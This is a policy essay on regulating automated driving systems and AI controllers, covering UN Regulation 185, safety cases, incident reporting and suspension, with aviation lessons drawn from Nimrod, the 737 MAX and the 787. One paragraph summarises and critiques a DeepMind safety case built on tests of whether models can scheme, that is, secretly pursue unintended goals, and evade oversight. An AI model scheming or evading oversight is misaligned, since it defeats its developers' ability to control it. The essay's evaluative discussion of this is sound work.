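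UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It will bind the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to a 1998 agreement instead. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) describes regulations under this agreement as non-binding templates. The one on automated driving systems is number 26, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to begin moving the template into its national rules, and must notify the World Forum in writing if it decides it can't.

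The table combines summaries from Inside Global Tech, UN News (2026) and Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026).

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Driving | Show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver in normal, critical and failure situations |
| Safety management | Run an audited system for finding and controlling risks, from design to the end of the vehicle's life |
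| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulator is credible |
| Service | Monitor the vehicles, report safety problems and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data |

The vehicle also can't depend on software that keeps learning while it drives, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Approvals for these vehicles, like the first aviation approvals, will therefore cover frozen models.

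Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The official notice, which the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so, after which the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027, but Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said it would take effect within about a month. The regulation won't put driverless cars on the road by itself, because individual countries will still issue the approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

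The guidance on interpreting the two documents will probably arrive later than that. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the responsible working party sent a draft to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The first applicants may therefore have to write their safety cases before the guidance is final.

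The main standard, the competent and careful driver, leaves a lot open. A draft explanation listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls it a general concept. The draft lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept and does not rank one approach above another. In May, the UK had suggested naming two approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, or describe how a careful driver behaves and check that the system behaves the same way.

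The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs about 33.5 metres. A self-driving car that stops in 28 metres is worse than the first driver and better than the second, and a manufacturer could call either driver competent and careful. The authority therefore has to challenge the choice of driver as hard as it challenges the measurement.

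Even basic terms are still under discussion. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), and the working party postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Fewer fixed tests

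According to the same session reports, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Any list of staged tests covers only a tiny fraction of the combinations of conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), and a manufacturer that knows the list can tune its product to it, as Volkswagen did with emissions. A fixed test also suits the vehicles it was written for. An authority would learn little about a delivery robot with no seats from a test written for a motorway car. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones when NHTSA asked for comments (AAMVA, 2026).

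The argument against safety cases is that a fixed test gives a result that is hard to dispute. If a rule requires a car travelling at 40 km/h to stop for a dummy child, an engineer at a small authority can see when it fails. A safety case of several thousand pages, written by the people who know the system best and have most to gain from approval, is much harder to reject. Safety cases from two manufacturers are also hard to compare, since each has its own claims and reference driver.

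Mutual recognition makes this worse. One national authority examines the case, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept its approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January whether the required competencies would also apply to authorities that only accept another authority's approval. The UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. This division of labour is sensible, but a manufacturer can choose where to apply, so one easily persuaded authority could expose drivers and pedestrians in many other countries to an unsafe system.

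The rules do let the authority's assessors run confirmatory tests, which can be virtual. A European Commission proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains how they might choose the scenarios, for instance from the system's description, its ODD and the claims in its safety case. An assessor who takes every scenario from the manufacturer's case and runs it on the manufacturer's simulator would probably repeat the manufacturer's oversights, so the useful tests are those drawn from other sources, such as a visit to the hall on a rainy day in the case of the truck.

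*UN Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Formally Approved* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's national standard combines the core of the global regulation with a uniform set of test scenarios and more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The EU's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also combine the two approaches, using the manufacturer's safety documentation to supplement performance requirements and tests.

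Combining fixed scenarios with a safety case seems better than using either alone. Fixed scenarios work well as a minimum requirement, because an authority shouldn't need a long argument to reject a car that fails a simple one. But passing them shouldn't be enough for approval, and an authority that has watched a car pass fifty of them may be tempted to read the safety case less carefully.

### The Nimrod safety case

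On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the crash, and its hazards included fuel meeting a hot pipe in that part of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called the exercise the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had been there for decades, but he found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of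 the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The review also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for supporting the sign-off without properly checking the reports.

No learned component was involved, and the same thing could have happened with a checklist. But the safety case has a weakness of its own, because the people who write it start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe.

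Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having them written largely by the people who operate the equipment. Length matters because a reviewer with a month can think about what is missing from 200 pages, but is likely to spend that month checking cross-references if given 5,000.

The developers of an AI controller may assume it is "safe anyway" because it has a good operating record. After tens of millions of miles of good driving, for example, a robotaxi company's engineers may sincerely regard the safety case as a record of something they already know. But Cruise had also driven many miles before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

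### Making the argument harder to fool

The Nimrod had an independent reviewer, so independent review, the most common reply to the Nimrod criticism, is not enough by itself. It helps only if reviewers have time to read the safety case, access to the underlying data and nothing to lose by rejecting the case. A public authority has less to lose than a consultant paid by the applicant, but it may have less time and less access to the data, since few authorities employ many people who understand neural networks.

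A second reply is to make the search for objections part of the case. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Bloomfield and Rushby ask the case's writers to record each objection, or "defeater", they considered, along with the evidence that answered it or the reason for accepting the remaining doubt. The truck's case would then list "wet floor" with the speed limit that addresses it. A short list, or one with only weak objections, may be a sign that the search was not thorough.

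Reviewers can also measure how well they find mistakes. Suppose someone plants ten mistakes in a copy of the safety case, such as an untested assumption or a test set that overlaps with the training data. The reviewers find seven of them, along with 14 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers found about 70% of them, so the case contained about 20 and about six remain. Genuine mistakes are probably harder to spot, because the author of the case overlooked them, so six is probably too low.

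Putting a number on the whole argument is more doubtful. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine confidence in individual claims into confidence in the top claim, but Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined a dozen of these in 2017 and found cases in which they gave implausible answers. For the truck, it is better to report a 90% figure for two claims and a judgement about the third, because multiplying them into a single percentage would hide the weakest part.

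Developers of general AI models have also begun to write safety cases. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind outlined one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Its top claim is that a model is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The supporting claims are that the model is bad at evading oversight and at reasoning about its own situation. As evidence, the team ran five tests of evading oversight and eleven of situational reasoning, and no model reached a worrying level in either.

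This argument has the right structure, and tests could refute its claim, but it lacks much of what the truck's case contains. The truck's top claim names a hall and a rate of collisions, whereas the model's claim is only that it lacks an ability, so a reader can't tell which equipment the model might control, who could be hurt or what would stop it if the claim were wrong. The model's case also has no second barrier like the truck's scanner, so it depends entirely on the sixteen tests resembling what a scheming model would need to do. The argument no longer holds once a more capable model passes those tests. A developer that wanted such a model to control equipment would have to start from the equipment's hazards and treat inability as one claim among several.

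### The first vehicles in service

Authorities can limit the harm from a mistaken approval by restricting how many units it covers at first. The EU first allowed fully automated vehicles only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of a type per year. The European Commission's industry department, DG GROW, describes this as a first step to collect evidence before approval for unlimited numbers, beginning with automated parking.

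If each of 1,500 cars drove 50,000 kilometres in a year, the fleet would cover 75 million kilometres. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive about six times that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A small series can therefore reveal frequent problems, such as confusion at roadworks, but it can't show that fatal accidents are rare. An authority that removes the limit after an uneventful year is still relying mostly on the safety case.

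### What companies have to report

After approval, the rules depend heavily on who must report what, and how soon. The table compares road vehicles with airliners.

| | Road vehicles | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a defect | In the US, within five working days after the manufacturer decides that there is a safety defect | To the FAA within 24 hours after the manufacturer establishes that a listed failure has occurred; to EASA within 72 hours |
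| Changing the design | In the US, the manufacturer decides; under type approval, it must return to the authority if the change affects what the authority approved | The authority, or a company it has authorised, approves every change |
| Stopping operation | A recall usually leaves vehicles on the road until the repair; some authorities can suspend a company's permit | The authority can ground the fleet or forbid flight until owners make a repair |

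The time limits matter less than the definition of a reportable event. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and in 2026 it sought approval to reinstate this requirement in modified form, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The requirement doesn't cover a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone, because that isn't a crash. In Austin, the school district's records revealed a pattern of robotaxis doing this.

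The UN rules go further. A proposed explanation listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make a deviation, degradation or limitation reportable if it affects the system's ability to drive within its declared ODD and presents an unreasonable risk. Passing a school bus would qualify. But the company decides what is unreasonable, at least at first, and its engineers may sincerely regard a near miss as normal variation. A threshold set in advance, like the eight stops a month for the truck, leaves less room for that judgment.

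Reports can also be incomplete. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after NHTSA found that its reports on the 2023 collision had left out that the car dragged a pedestrian. The recorder that the UN rules require should make such omissions easier to detect, if the authority asks for the data.

Reporting can lead regulators to act quickly when failures are unmistakable, as it did with the Boeing 787. In its safety assessment, Boeing estimated that a main battery would emit smoke less than once per 10 million flight hours. By mid-January 2013, the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and two batteries had failed and emitted smoke. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been about one in 20,000. Nobody had died when the FAA grounded the American aircraft on 16 January, nine days after the first fire, and other authorities did the same.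 Investigators later found that the assessment hadn't allowed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside the battery.

The 737 MAX shows that collecting reports and calculating the risk are not enough if the regulator misjudges how long an aircraft can fly with a known fault. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. That December, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the design. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened in March 2019.

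### Changes to an approved system

Software changes far more often in cars than in airliners. A robotaxi company may release a new version every few weeks, and each release weakens the statistical evidence gathered on the previous version. American rules did not require Waymo to get approval for its August 2025 release, after which its cars began driving past stopped school buses.

Countries with type approval have a procedure for this. UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to assess whether each update affects a system that the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. The weak point is the manufacturer's assessment. Under this rule, Waymo's engineers would have had to realise that their change to how the software predicted other road users' movements could also change how the car treated a bus.

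A well-organised safety case helps here, because it shows which claims rest on which evidence. If the factory truck's developers retrain the network, the 3,000 supervised hours no longer support the first claim. The braking tests still support the second, because the scanner and brakes have not changed. Someone has to review the third claim, in case the new network makes mistakes in conditions that also affect the scanner. The company can then repeat a few weeks of testing instead of all of it, and the assessor can see why. This works less well for a vehicle that uses one large network for nearly everything, since almost any change would affect almost every claim.

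The UN rules will change as well. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs and motor sport, called the new regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. A vehicle approved in 2027 may therefore still be on the road when authorities expect considerably more of new vehicles.

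### Suspension and return to service

An authority that finds a serious fault can narrow the operating conditions, suspend the approval or withdraw it. Narrowing the conditions is often enough. Waymo itself took flood-prone roads out of its cars' ODD while it worked on a permanent correction. Suspension is better when nobody yet knows how far the fault extends, or when the authority no longer trusts the company's account. California had both reasons when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

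Mutual recognition complicates the decision. Under the 1958 agreement, a country that finds non-conforming vehicles must notify the authority that approved them, and can ban their sale and use in its territory until the manufacturer corrects the fault. But a self-driving car might conform to its approved design and still be dangerous in a situation that the safety case omitted. The country would then have to argue that the safety case was wrong, using evidence held by the manufacturer and another country's authority. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids some of this difficulty by adding a national authorisation, which the government can suspend or withdraw. Gardner notes that much of the detailed legislation for it is still to come.

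Suspending a robotaxi fleet is easy, because the company can call the cars back to their depots within hours. Grounding aircraft is more disruptive, because airlines lose them for months and passengers lose their flights, which may be one reason the FAA hesitated over the 737 MAX. Suspension could become as disruptive on the ground once all of a city's buses or a port's cranes depend on the same software. An authority would then be under pressure to keep a doubtful system running, so it is best to agree the conditions for suspension before the first approval, when nobody yet depends on the system.

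A system taken out of service after a failure needs a separate safety argument before it returns. The 737 MAX flew again in the United States after 20 months, with new pilot training and software that compared two sensors. The 787 returned after about three months, although investigators had not yet established what started the battery failures. Boeing had put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft, so the FAA could accept that a battery might fail again without endangering the flight. An AI controller whose failure no one can fully explain could return on similar terms, with a stronger fallback or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). The company would have to show that the new protection works even if the original fault is still there.
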